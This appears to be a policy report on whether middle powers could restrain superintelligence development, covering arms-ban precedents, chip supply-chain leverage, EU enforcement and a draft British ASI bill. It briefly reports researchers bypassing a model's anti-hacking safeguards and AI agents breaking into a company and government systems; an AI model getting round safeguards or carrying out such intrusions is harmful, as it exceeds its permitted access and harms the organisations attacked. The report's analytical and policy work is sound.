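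The United States never joined the treaty, mainly because it wanted mines to defend South Korea, but for decades it behaved much like a member. Amnesty International USA wrote during the first Trump administration that the country had not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in 2002. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992 and producing them in 1997.

The dates only partly fit the claim, common among the treaty's supporters, that it produced this restraint. The United States had stopped exports four years before Axworthy's challenge. In November 1996, it also helped Canada propose a UN resolution calling for an international ban, which a committee passed by 141 votes to none, as Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Ottawa Conference On Anti-Personnel Mines* reports. Canada was therefore pushing a government that already supported limits on mines.

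The treaty may have had more influence later. In 2014, President Obama gave up the use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, and the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary* said it could put American troops at a "severe disadvantage". But *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) finds no new American production or use in the years that followed. Officials may have been reluctant to use a weapon that most allies had banned, or they may simply have had no need for it.

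President Biden restored most of the limits in 2022, then made an exception in late 2024 to send mines to Ukraine. The Department of War (2025), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued the current rules in a memorandum on 2 December 2025. They remove all geographic limits and let regional military commanders authorise the use of mines. The mines must destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them, but the treaty bans even these. The policy is interim, and the memorandum called for a review to recommend a permanent one within 90 days.

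A month after that deadline, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) was still asking what the policy was. It also asked about images that appeared to show American anti-vehicle mines near Iranian villages in March 2026. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the system that drops them can also scatter anti-personnel mines. Neither American use of the system nor the presence of anti-personnel mines has been confirmed.

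### Why five countries left

Five of Russia's neighbours joined the landmine treaty gradually. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) dates Lithuania's ratification to 2003, Estonia's accession to 2004 and Latvia's to 2005, while Finland and Poland joined in 2012 or soon after. All five reconsidered after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. The campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports that these are the first withdrawals in the treaty's history and that Poland is trying to buy almost 15 million mines. That is more than a quarter of the number that all members have destroyed.

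The exit rules may have encouraged the five to leave early. Members can withdraw with six months' notice, but not while they are fighting a war. Ukraine was already at war, so it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead, and the other members rejected the suspension as unlawful. A government that thinks it may need mines therefore has to leave before a war starts. A treaty on superintelligence would face a similar problem, because a member that feared a rival was close to ASI would want to leave while it could still catch up.

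An analysis on ReliefWeb argues that these governments withdrew less to add a useful weapon than to show that they would do anything to defend themselves. If so, abandoning a ban, like adopting one, can be a credible signal of resolve.

So far, the five withdrawals have not led to a wider exodus. The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the latest reporting period. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes a ban will last, because these countries accepted it when they felt safe and left when a neighbour that had never joined became dangerous.

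### The treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons

The campaign against nuclear weapons borrowed from the campaign against landmines. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the treaty to a group of non-nuclear states that wanted to revive disarmament by focusing on what nuclear war would do to people. They hoped for progress at the NPT's 2015 review conference, and when it failed, they wrote their own treaty without waiting for the nuclear states.

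Smaller states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). It forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Most members had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, so they gave up little more by joining. A country that relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence would have to give up more, and no NATO member has joined.

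The nuclear states rejected the treaty from the start. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they intended never to join. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, held in New York in late 2026.

The treaty has had no visible effect on their arsenals. SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, estimated the world total at about 14,900 warheads in 2017 and 12,200 in 2025, but the total fell because the United States and Russia dismantled warheads they had already retired. China's stock more than doubled over the same period, to about 600. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that the president of the UN General Assembly expects the world total to grow and pointed out that the last treaty limiting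 American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

Spending has risen too. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the Nobel Peace Prize for its work on the treaty, estimated that the nine states spent $72.6 billion on nuclear weapons in 2020 and $100.2 billion in 2024, without adjusting for inflation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's military growth are more plausible causes of the increase than the treaty, but the figures make it hard to claim that the treaty has restrained any state that has nuclear weapons.

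ICAN's leader, Melissa Parke, told reporters at the review conference that the treaty had already influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had expanded a law on compensation for victims of its own. Both decisions concern past tests, and veterans and victims had campaigned at home for years, so the timing is weak evidence of the treaty's influence. A clearer result of the treaty is a new UN-run programme, agreed by its members at the same conference, that will match communities harmed by testing with offers of help. The members postponed a trust fund to pay for such help.

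Campaigners also hope to make nuclear weapons harder to finance. In 2018, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its investments in companies that make them. The Netherlands had voted against the treaty the year before, so the treaty may have influenced a fund whose government rejected it. But ABP dropped its tobacco investments at the same time, which suggests that it was reviewing its ethical standards more broadly.

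Losing a few investors does little harm to weapons makers because governments pay for their products. AI companies depend much more on private investors, so similar pressure might hurt them more. But investors would have a much stronger reason to resist that pressure, since avoiding AI could mean missing enormous profits.

Public opinion has not changed governments' positions either, as Japan's refusal to join shows.

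The treaty's text is also less useful as preparation than Ireland's resolution was. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance*, the treaty does not specify who would verify that a nuclear state had dismantled its arsenal. Members can appoint an authority later, but a nuclear power that decided to disarm now would still have to negotiate verification, the hardest part.

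### How norms spread

Political scientists have tried to explain why some of these efforts spread and others do not. The best-known account is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. They define a norm as a standard of proper behaviour for a certain kind of actor, such as a state, and describe three stages in its development.

1. In the first stage, campaigners and sympathetic governments persuade others that some behaviour is wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink call these people "norm entrepreneurs".
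2. If enough states agree, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which others adopt it quickly. They may want other governments' approval, or want to think of themselves as the kind of state that follows such rules. Persuasion at home matters less at this stage.
3. Eventually, states take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Which states adopt it also matters, because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without certain "critical" states.

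Landmines fit this account closely. By May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban, roughly a third of the total. Britain and France, which both produced mines, then decided to support it, and about 120 states signed the treaty that December. But Finnemore and Sikkink used landmines as one of their examples, so the case is not an independent test of their account.

The nuclear ban treaty is a better test because it came almost 20 years later. A third of the UN's 193 members is 65, and the treaty now has 75 members, or 39%. Another 26 states have signed without ratifying. If a third were enough, other states should be joining quickly, but membership rose only from 74 to 75 between September 2025 and December 2026.

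Finnemore and Sikkink's theory can explain this, since every critical state is missing. The explanation is convincing here because anyone could have named the nine nuclear states as critical in advance. Used carelessly, it would make the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders could explain any failure by calling some state that hadn't joined critical.

Ireland's success followed a different order. The General Assembly unanimously supported the 1961 resolution, but the resolution had no binding force until the superpowers negotiated a treaty. Most other states then joined a treaty that the critical states had largely written. New Zealand's policy never reached a tipping point.

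For superintelligence, the United States and China are the obvious critical states, and Britain may be another because Google DeepMind is based there. Sixty-five countries without a frontier laboratory could ban superintelligence and reach the one-third threshold without making anyone much less likely to build it. Their bans would matter mainly if they helped win over one of the critical states.

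The withdrawals from the landmine treaty point to a gap in the theory, which covers how states adopt norms much more fully than how they abandon them. Finland and Poland had followed the ban for more than a decade and seemed to have taken it for granted. American practice also shows that a country can follow a norm for 30 years because it has little reason to break it, and observers may not be able to tell this from commitment to the norm until the country has such a reason.

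### The initiatives that nobody remembers

These four cases are a poor guide to how often small states succeed, because of selection bias. Historians and campaigners write about the initiatives that achieved something or at least caused a famous dispute, and most failures are forgotten.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that small states launch 40 initiatives and four succeed. Historians write books about all four successes and four of the failures. Someone who reads all the books will conclude that half of such initiatives succeed, when the true figure is one in ten.

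O'Driscoll places the non-proliferation resolutions within Aiken's wider efforts to relieve Cold War tension, which included a 1957 proposal for foreign troops to pull back from the dividing line in Europe. Few people remember that proposal because nothing came of it. In the same year, the Polish foreign minister, Adam Rapacki, proposed a nuclear-free zone in Central Europe, which NATO rejected. In 1997, while Canada was celebrating the landmine treaty, Costa Rica circulated a model treaty at the UN to abolish nuclear weapons, but the nuclear states never negotiated on it.

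The bias can also make small states look less influential than they were. If a small state's early warning prevents anyone from developing a weapon, there is no arms race for historians to study, and quiet influence on an official in Washington may leave no record. But these possibilities cannot show that any particular initiative worked, because a complete failure would leave the same absence of evidence.

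A fair estimate would start with a list not selected by outcome, such as every disarmament proposal that non-nuclear states made at the UN in one decade, and track what happened to each. The famous cases are more useful for showing how influence works when it succeeds. Historians can trace the route from Ireland's resolution to a treaty with similar wording. Anyone who claims that a ban on superintelligence would have similar influence should be able to describe the route it would take, including who in Washington or Beijing would use the text and why.

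### How superintelligence differs

Everyone in the landmine talks knew what a landmine was, yet the United States has argued for years that self-destructing mines are different enough to keep. Governments do not agree on what counts as superintelligence, and there is no example to inspect. A company could therefore accept a ban in principle and insist that its newest model was only a better assistant.

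The industries also differ. A landmine manufacturer has few customers besides armies, so a government can close most of its domestic market by no longer buying mines. AI companies sell to millions of businesses and consumers, and many of the methods that might lead to superintelligence also improve the products they sell today. A strict ban on developing ASI could therefore affect one of the world's fastest-growing industries, whereas banning mines cost the world economy almost nothing.

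On this point, the NPT is a closer precedent than the landmine treaty. Nuclear technology can also generate electricity, and the NPT promised its members access to peaceful uses in return for forgoing nuclear weapons, with inspectors to check that they complied. MIRI's plan for shared computing follows the same logic. But uranium enrichment requires special facilities, while a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that trains a harmless one.

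The time available may also be much shorter. More than 11 years passed between Aiken's speech and the NPT's entry into force, which would be too slow if forecasters who expect ASI within a decade are right. Canada's process would be fast enough, but it was fast because it left out the countries that disagreed. The landmine treaty was still worth having without those countries, because every minefield its members cleared made people nearby safer. A treaty without the countries most likely to build ASI would leave almost all of the danger in place.

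None of the four cases resembles a decision by Britain to close a leading laboratory. Ireland and most members of the nuclear ban treaty promised not to build weapons they had no plans to build. Canada destroyed a small stockpile, and New Zealand gave up protection rather than a weapon. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how other governments would respond to a British ban.

Because nobody has superintelligence yet, it would in one respect be easier to ban than existing weapons. No army has built its plans around ASI, and no government would have to destroy an arsenal. The ban on laser weapons designed to blind people is an encouraging precedent. Sweden and the Red Cross campaigned for it, governments agreed to it in 1995 before any army had widely used such weapons, and the United States, Russia and China all later joined. But the great powers could give up blinding lasers without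 losing much military strength, whereas many people in Washington believe that ASI would decide who dominates the world.

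## What middle powers can withhold, and what can be withheld from them

Middle powers make things that the great powers need for AI, an advantage that smaller states lacked in those arms campaigns. American companies design the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and Korean companies supply most of the memory. However, most middle powers depend on the United States for AI models, cloud computing and military protection.

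### The chip supply chain

The shares below are mostly 2025 estimates, including figures from the research firms Counterpoint and TrendForce and the research institute Epoch AI. The replacement times are rough judgements, because countries have rarely had to replace any of these things quickly.

| What a state could withhold | Share of the world total | Who controls it | Time to replace it | Use against Washington |
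|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch lithography machines | All of the most advanced type | The Netherlands, with overlapping American claims | Probably a decade or more | None |
| Japanese chipmaking materials | About 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat chips | Japan | One to several years | None |
| Korean memory | About 80% of the type that AI chips use | South Korea, with overlapping American claims | Two to four years | None |
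| Taiwanese fabrication | About 70% of contract chipmaking | Taiwan, with overlapping American claims | Five years or more | None |
| Data-centre sites | About 10% of AI computing power is outside the United States and China | The host country, but Washington licenses the chips | One to three years | None |
| Researchers | About a third of leading researchers took their first degree outside the United States and China | The researchers themselves | Varies by person | None |
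| Consumer markets | The EU has about 18% of world GDP | Each government, or the EU | Companies cannot replace them but can leave | Fines and bans on American companies |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the smallest circuits on chips. The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, but the United States also claims authority over some of them. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) describes how these claims conflicted over an older type of machine, deep ultraviolet (DUV). In September 2023, the Netherlands began requiring licences for the better DUV models. A month later, the United States restricted two more models because they contained American parts. In 2024, the Dutch took over licensing those two and copied some of the American wording into their own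 rules.

The Netherlands has used this power only against China, and largely under American pressure. The closest it has come to defying Washington is its opposition to the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 that would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on DUV machines before Washington enforced its own. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025, and its finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing machines there could cut revenue by 14–15%. Refusing to withhold more from China is much less drastic than withholding anything from the United States, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Netherlands has also joined the American-led Pax Silica group.

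Withholding maintenance might give middle powers more leverage than withholding new machines. IO+ reports that Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's servicing, Chinese factories would produce more and more defective chips within 12–18 months. Factories in Taiwan and Arizona would presumably have similar trouble if ASML's engineers stopped coming. However, the chips already in data centres would keep working, so even this would do little to stop a company that expected to build ASI within two years.

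Unlike most penalties, a Dutch embargo on the American supply chain would leave both the United States and China short of the best chipmaking machines, because China already cannot buy them. In the worked example, penalising only one racer failed to slow the race. China may eventually escape the restriction. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The United States could also retaliate directly, because ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego.

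A dominant supplier that restricts exports can lead its customers to depend on it less, as Japan did with South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export licensing for three chipmaking materials that South Korea bought mostly from Japanese companies. The move caused alarm, but Korean chip factories kept running. Japan continued to grant some licences, while the Korean government paid for domestic substitutes and companies looked for other suppliers. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

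South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. Counterpoint estimated that SK Hynix and Samsung supplied 79% of it in the second quarter of 2025, and Micron, an American company, supplied the rest. A Korean embargo would slow the production of AI chips without stopping it. Since December 2024, the United States has restricted sales of this memory to China even when Korean factories make it, on the ground that they use American technology. The United States also has leverage over South Korea because both Korean companies need its permission to import equipment for their factories in China, and about 28,500 American troops help defend the country.

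Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding chips, but it has the least freedom to do so. TSMC, its largest chipmaker, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. The government has used export controls politically at least once, when it announced limits on chip sales to South Africa in September 2025 over the status of its office there, then suspended them within days. Using them against Washington would alienate the only country likely to defend Taiwan if China attacked. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would also struggle to join a treaty on ordinary terms. Its leverage is also shrinking. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and in January 2026 Taiwanese companies pledged to invest $250 billion in the United States as part of a trade deal.

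An embargo by one of these states would also hurt the others first. Bloomberg's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung among ASML's customers. A Dutch embargo would therefore reach American AI companies only after damaging Taiwan and South Korea. The Netherlands would need their agreement, or it would start a quarrel with the countries whose help it needed most.

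Forethought's plan to bargain for access to advanced AI depends on the same supply chain. Because the United States might break the deal once superintelligence made its allies' chips unnecessary, Forethought suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres. It expects governments to consider this only once they understand how much is at stake. A country would have to choose between this bargain and an embargo, since it cannot promise chips in return for frontier AI and also withhold them until work on frontier AI stops.

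### Sites, researchers and customers

Refusing to host data centres would do little by itself to slow superintelligence development. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. A company refused by Norway or Canada could build in Texas if it found enough electricity there. Hosting more data centres would give middle powers something to withdraw later, but the United States would still decide whether they could import American chips.

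Governments have even less control over researchers, who can emigrate. A state could make it a crime for its citizens to work on ASI abroad, as MIRI's treaty would require, but a researcher in California could avoid prosecution by not returning home. Offering researchers jobs might work better. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed advocate who had recently visited California and found people at the leading companies "very concerned" about the speed of development and hoping that middle powers would act. Middle powers could test how sincere these people are by offering them visas and well-paid safety work.

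Access to customers is the only leverage that middle powers have already used on American AI companies. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding age checks and letting Europeans object to the use of their data for training. Italy acted alone and got changes that also benefited people elsewhere. But OpenAI could make those changes easily, without altering its plans for more powerful models.

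In a Project Syndicate article in October 2026, LaForge and Orr proposed that middle powers use this leverage jointly. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and report incidents through a common system. On IMF and UN estimates, this group has more than a quarter of both the world's GDP and its population, so it would exceed both thresholds in the coalition plan.

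Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue, makes a quarter of it in the markets of such a group, and keeps 40% of those sales as profit. Leaving those markets would cost it $5 billion a year. It would readily spend $200 million a year on tests and audits to stay, but it would not give up a project that it expected to be worth $500 billion. The group can therefore use market access to secure safety measures much more easily than to end ASI development.

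The proposal also applies when a company releases a model, but the danger may begin earlier, because it could train a superintelligent system and use it only inside its own laboratories. Even if a model passed a test, a more capable successor might be unsafe. Still, shared tests would give middle powers first-hand evidence about American models. In the leadership experiments, the leader's example worked best when followers thought the leader knew something they did not.

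Companies can also withhold their products from middle powers. Meta withheld some of its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. If a company withdrew from every country in a group of middle powers, customers would lose a product they might need for work, and each government would come under pressure to make an exception. The group would probably hold together best if it began by requiring tests that the leading companies already undergo voluntarily.

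### What the EU can now enforce

The EU can begin without a new coalition, because the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the example, 3% would be $1.5 billion.

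The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The rules cover every leading American company that sells in Europe, and the European Commission can enforce them without any new national laws.

But the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. It does not ban superintelligence, and it exempts research and development before a product reaches that market. The Commission could plausibly keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but it would have a much weaker legal case for ordering an American company to stop training one in Texas. Political will also matters, since withdrawing a popular model would anger both European businesses and the White House.

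### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Washington demonstrated its own leverage soon after Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the treasury secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

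The government acted within about a day. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and argued that other public models could find the same flaws. But it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

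On 26 June, a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to some American organisations. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised American agencies computing power for their own tests and earlier access to future models.

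The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised that using software remotely was not an export unless the user received the underlying technology or code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the order before the month ended. A foreign government that relied on American courts to protect its access could therefore wait longer for a ruling than the cut-off lasted.

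The episode weakens the argument that keeping quiet will keep the models available to middle powers. Germany and Japan lost Fable 5 without having offended anyone. British users also lost access in June, even though AISI had helped test the safeguards before release. Being useful to Washington, as Forethought advises, may improve a country's chances of keeping access, but does not guarantee it.

The episode also makes deliberate retaliation easier to imagine. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so this order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones, which gave Washington a reason to end it. An order to block users in one country would be much easier to follow, because companies already restrict their products by location. But Anthropic's older models remained available throughout, so 18 days without the newest one is a poor guide to what a country would suffer if it lost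 every American model for a year.

Europeans disagreed about what to do next. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for joint investment on the scale of Airbus, while Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access through contracts backed by trade threats. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company wanted to keep serving its customers and the US government would not let it. Röttger's trade threats do address Washington, but they would use up some of the leverage a government might want for a stance against ASI.

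### Dependence on cloud services and protection

A company can switch AI models in days or weeks, but moving its records and software to a different cloud provider can take years. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* cites an EU estimate that the bloc relies on outside providers for more than 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure. Synergy Research, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market. Raconteur also finds that most European businesses still put performance ahead of independence, so their governments cannot assume they would switch willingly.

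Dependence on American protection is harder to escape. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it towards ceasefire talks, and resumed after Ukraine accepted an American proposal. If Washington would do that to a country at war, a threat to reduce cooperation with Poland or South Korea would be believable. New Zealand lost its American security guarantee after it barred nuclear ships and managed without it, but it had no hostile neighbour.

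### Trade pressure over digital rules

Canada's experience in 2025 shows how quickly trade pressure can work. Its digital services tax took 3% of the revenue that large technology companies earned from Canadian users, and the first payments, roughly US$2 billion, were due on 30 June. President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June because of the tax. Canada cancelled the tax two days later, and the talks resumed.

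The decision made financial sense because the United States bought about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports, and the tax raised little by comparison. But on 1 August, Trump still raised tariffs on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October he ended the talks again over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

Other governments responded differently. India scrapped its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025 while it was negotiating with Washington. Britain kept its 2% digital services tax in a trade deal that May, but in December the United States suspended a separate technology agreement, partly out of frustration with the tax. Also in December, the EU fined Elon Musk's company X €120 million under its online safety rules. The American trade representative then named European companies, including Mistral, that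 might face restrictions in return, and the State Department barred a former EU commissioner from entering the country. The EU defended its right to regulate. Its larger market and settled law probably made this easier.

These were disputes about money and control of American companies, and a stance against ASI might involve neither. A ban on developing superintelligence in Canada would take nothing from OpenAI or Google unless they planned to develop it there. Conditions on sales or a chip embargo would hurt American companies directly. The measures that could slow the race are therefore the most likely to draw retaliation, and a government that responded as Canada did would drop them first.

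### What a ban would forgo

Opponents of a ban also argue that a country that adopts one would lose its AI industry. Canada is a useful test because its government has just invested in that industry. Global News reports that shortly before the 2026 federal budget, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere and said Canada was not waiting for others to decide the future of AI. Cohere mainly sells models to businesses and governments, so a ban on superintelligence need not affect its main business. The investment may still influence how Canada writes a ban, since a government that owns part of a developer has a financial reason to define superintelligence narrowly.

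The economic cost of a ban depends largely on how it defines superintelligence development. If a law forbade only a finished system far beyond human ability, no company in a middle power would have to stop anything it does today. If it used MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, France would be outlawing the main product line of Mistral, its leading AI company. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral trained Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times that limit. A law that forbade research specifically aimed at ASI would fall between these two, and companies would dispute how much it restricted them.

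Britain has more to lose because it hosts Google DeepMind. Chatham House calls DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google, for more than $500 million, a cautionary tale and a major strategic loss. A narrow ban would let DeepMind continue its work on protein structure and weather forecasting, and perhaps on its general-purpose Gemini models. A broad ban could push the Gemini researchers to California, and Britain would lose their taxes, their expertise and some influence over them.

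The industry's best argument is that even a narrow ban might deter investors and founders, who would fear that a later government would extend it. Nobody has measured this effect for ASI, because no country has passed such a ban. A fixed definition and a clear list of permitted research would reduce the worry, but they would also make the law easier to evade as methods changed.

Most other middle powers would lose little from a narrow ban. RUSI argues that countries such as Britain and Canada should stop trying to match the great powers on AGI and instead use AI in farming, shipbuilding and healthcare. Nearly all of that would remain legal. Those uses depend on access to good models, so the larger economic risk for these countries is that Washington restricts what they can import.

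### Which states have enough leverage

The EU comes closest to being able to enforce a stance alone. It has the market, the laws and the officials to make American companies change how they test and release models. These would not be enough to make the companies abandon ASI, and the EU is a union of 27 states rather than a single country. A lone member such as Italy can win small changes, but a company could leave Italy more easily than it could leave the whole EU.

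The Netherlands could restrict the future supply of chips to both great powers, but it would have to give up much of its most valuable company's business and defy its main military ally. No Dutch government has come close to considering this. Taiwan has similar power over chips but even less freedom to use it. Britain could stop DeepMind's frontier work in London but has little control over work elsewhere.

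Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have much more leverage acting together than separately. The United States could turn to Micron if South Korea stopped selling memory, or pay for new chemical plants if Japan stopped selling photoresists. Replacing Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory at the same time would take far longer. The United States would also have to make three governments give in rather than one, although the first to do so would probably get the best terms.

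Canada, India, Brazil and Australia could exert economic pressure mainly as part of a joint market. BetaKit reported on a meeting where a policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development now, "nothing would happen", and concluded that Canada needed a coalition. Countries the size of New Zealand could not add noticeable economic pressure even as members of a coalition, so their stances would have to work by persuading others or helping to prepare a treaty.

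## The British bill to prohibit superintelligence

Britain has a leading AI laboratory, and one of its MPs has proposed restricting it without waiting for other countries. On 8 September 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. It would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the text with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Before Sobel introduced his bill, the group published a full draft, also titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft's definition of superintelligence is almost identical to the one that Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes from Sobel's bill.

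### What the draft forbids

The draft bill defines ASI as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Most other definitions compare AI with human intelligence. Defining ASI by what it could do to the state avoids arguments about whether a machine is cleverer than people, and it matches the main reason for fearing ASI. However, the definition could cover a hacking system with no ability in medicine or law, and it might exclude a system that reasoned better than every scientist but had no way to act outside its laboratory.

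ControlAI has changed its wording before. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal by Sobel that defined superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Read literally, that definition would exclude a system that endangered only Britain.

Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards ASI could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. For a company with a turnover of £100 billion, that would be £10 billion, more than three times the maximum under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The court would also have to order the destruction of the models, data and equipment involved, unless investigators needed them as evidence.

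Like MIRI's treaty, the draft also covers work that falls short of ASI, which it regulates through a list of "precursors":

| Precursor | What the draft covers at first | What the law would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from AI chips | Make major suppliers record their customers and report to the government |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills |
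| "Accelerants" | Automated AI research | Ban it, with the same penalties as for developing ASI |

The Home Secretary could add to these lists. Inspectors could enter a laboratory and test a system without letting its developer watch. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time when a precursor skill seemed to be approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no law. The draft provides no special right of appeal, so the company would have to ask a court to review the decision.

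The draft bill applies if a substantial part of the technical, computational or organisational work takes place in Britain, even if the model is trained abroad. It could therefore cover Google DeepMind researchers in London who design a model that Google trains in the United States. Managers in California who direct work in London could also be liable. But the draft exempts work done wholly abroad, so Google could comply by moving the researchers abroad.

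The draft would also require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty that banned ASI, provided for inspections and allowed members to pressure other states to join. The government could fulfil this duty without reaching an agreement. Britain would have to help convene a meeting of ministers at least every six months and consult its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The draft does not mention China, but the Home Secretary could invite any government.

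The domestic ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did. Britain would therefore enter these negotiations having already made its main concession, which is the problem Hoel identified in climate talks. Parliament could avoid this problem by delaying part of the ban until other states made similar commitments, but other governments might then doubt that Britain would ever act.

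### How the definition would apply to three systems

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would probably not count as ASI under the bill. A prosecutor would have to show that they could seriously damage Britain's security by overcoming its government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Breaking into a company is weak evidence of that. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reports that AI agents have also breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Those breaches are better evidence, but a government can usually keep working after one.

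OpenAI could still have broken the law if it had built those agents in Britain. The draft counts any work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as helping to develop ASI, so deliberately training a model to hack without human direction could lead to a life sentence. Wanting the model to find security flaws in order to fix them would be no defence. If the model became a better hacker by accident, the prosecution would have to prove recklessness. The draft makes that easier by presuming that a material improvement in a precursor skill creates a substantial risk of ASI.

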